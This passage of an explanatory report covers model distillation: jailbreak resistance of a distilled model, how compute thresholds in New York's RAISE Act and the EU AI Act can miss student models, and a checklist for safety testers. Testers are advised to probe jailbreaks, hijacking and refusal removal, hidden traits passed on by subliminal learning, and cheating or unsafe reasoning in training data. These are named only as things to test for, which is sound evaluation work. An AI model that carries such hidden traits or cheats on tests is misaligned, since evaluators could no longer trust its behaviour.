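The institutes compared finished models that differ in their base models, data and training, and did not design these evaluations to measure the effect of distillation. The 94% figure for R1-0528 shows that if DeepSeek trained the model on OpenAI's outputs, that training did not give it the American models' resistance to jailbreaks. It does not show whether the training made the model safer or less safe. To find out, a tester would also have to test the student before distillation and the teacher without its filters.

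### Why compute thresholds can miss a derived model

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A student can gain abilities from a teacher that took far more computation to train. In an invented example, a teacher with 500 billion active parameters trains on 40 trillion tokens, and a student with 30 billion parameters learns from a million of the teacher's answers.

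| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pre-training the student on 15 trillion tokens | $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Generating a million answers of 10,000 tokens with the teacher | $1.0 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Fine-tuning the student on the answers | $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ |
| RL in which the student writes 300 billion tokens | $7.2 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Total for the student | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Training the teacher | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ |

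The teacher exceeds a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, while the student reaches less than 3% of that threshold. A rule based only on the student's computation would not cover the student, even if it had acquired a dangerous ability from the teacher.

New York at first tried to cover such student models. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the 2025 version of the law, known as the RAISE Act, covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered models distilled from them at a computing cost above $5 million. At $2 per GPU hour and 400 trillion operations per second, the student in the example would cost about $3.9 million, so even this version would not have covered it.

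An earlier text of the bill from the New York State Senate also defined distillation narrowly, as supervised learning that uses a larger model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. This definition would have excluded students as large as their teachers, and probably students that learned only from a teacher's grades during RL.

New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that it removed the distillation provision and the dollar-cost threshold. The current text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning,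 RL or other material changes to "a preceding foundation model". The text does not mention distillation. A developer therefore apparently has to count the computation that produced another company's model if it fine-tunes that model's weights, but not if it trains a new model on that model's answers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its fullest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

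The European Union sets a lower threshold and counts more of the computation. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally require developers to include the computation used to generate synthetic training data. In the example, this adds only 0.4% to the student's total, which stays at 28% of the threshold. It would add far more for a model pre-trained on synthetic text. Generating 1,000 trillion tokens, the amount that ByteDance's Zhu Wenjia thinks a leading laboratory may need, takes $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations even with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. But a developer that buys answers from a closed model usually doesn't know the model's size, so it can only guess how much computation they took.

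Counting the teacher's whole training run would create the opposite problem, because a hobbyist who fine-tuned a tiny model on 1,000 answers would exceed the threshold. Testing directly for dangerous abilities is a better way to decide which derived models need regulation. The AI Act allows this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

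### What a tester needs to know

The student's training history helps a tester decide where to look for problems.

| What to find out | How to use it |
|---|---|
| Which models wrote, graded or selected training data | Check for those models' known weaknesses, and use unrelated models as judges |
| Whether any teacher shares the student's base model | Look for hidden traits as well as visible ones, because subliminal learning is strongest in this case |
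| The stage at which each teacher's outputs entered | Compare versions of the student saved before and after that stage |
| How much data each teacher supplied, and on what subjects | Test those subjects for new abilities, and test refusals even if the data contained no harmful requests |
| How the developer filtered the data | Look for benchmark questions, cheating and unsafe reasoning that the filters could have missed |

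Outsiders often cannot get this information. The RAISE Act requires developers of frontier models to publish details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not the names of any teacher models. A tester who lacks the training history should treat the student as a new model.

The tester can reuse the teacher's test questions but not its results. The tester should repeat tests of refusals, hijacking and jailbreaks in several languages, both in conversation and in long tasks with tools. Dangerous abilities should be measured with filters off, and the tests should include private benchmarks. If the student is open-weight, the tester should also try removing its refusals, since users can do the same. If the developer changes teachers or adds another round of RL, the tester should rerun the safety tests, because either can alter the student's behaviour.
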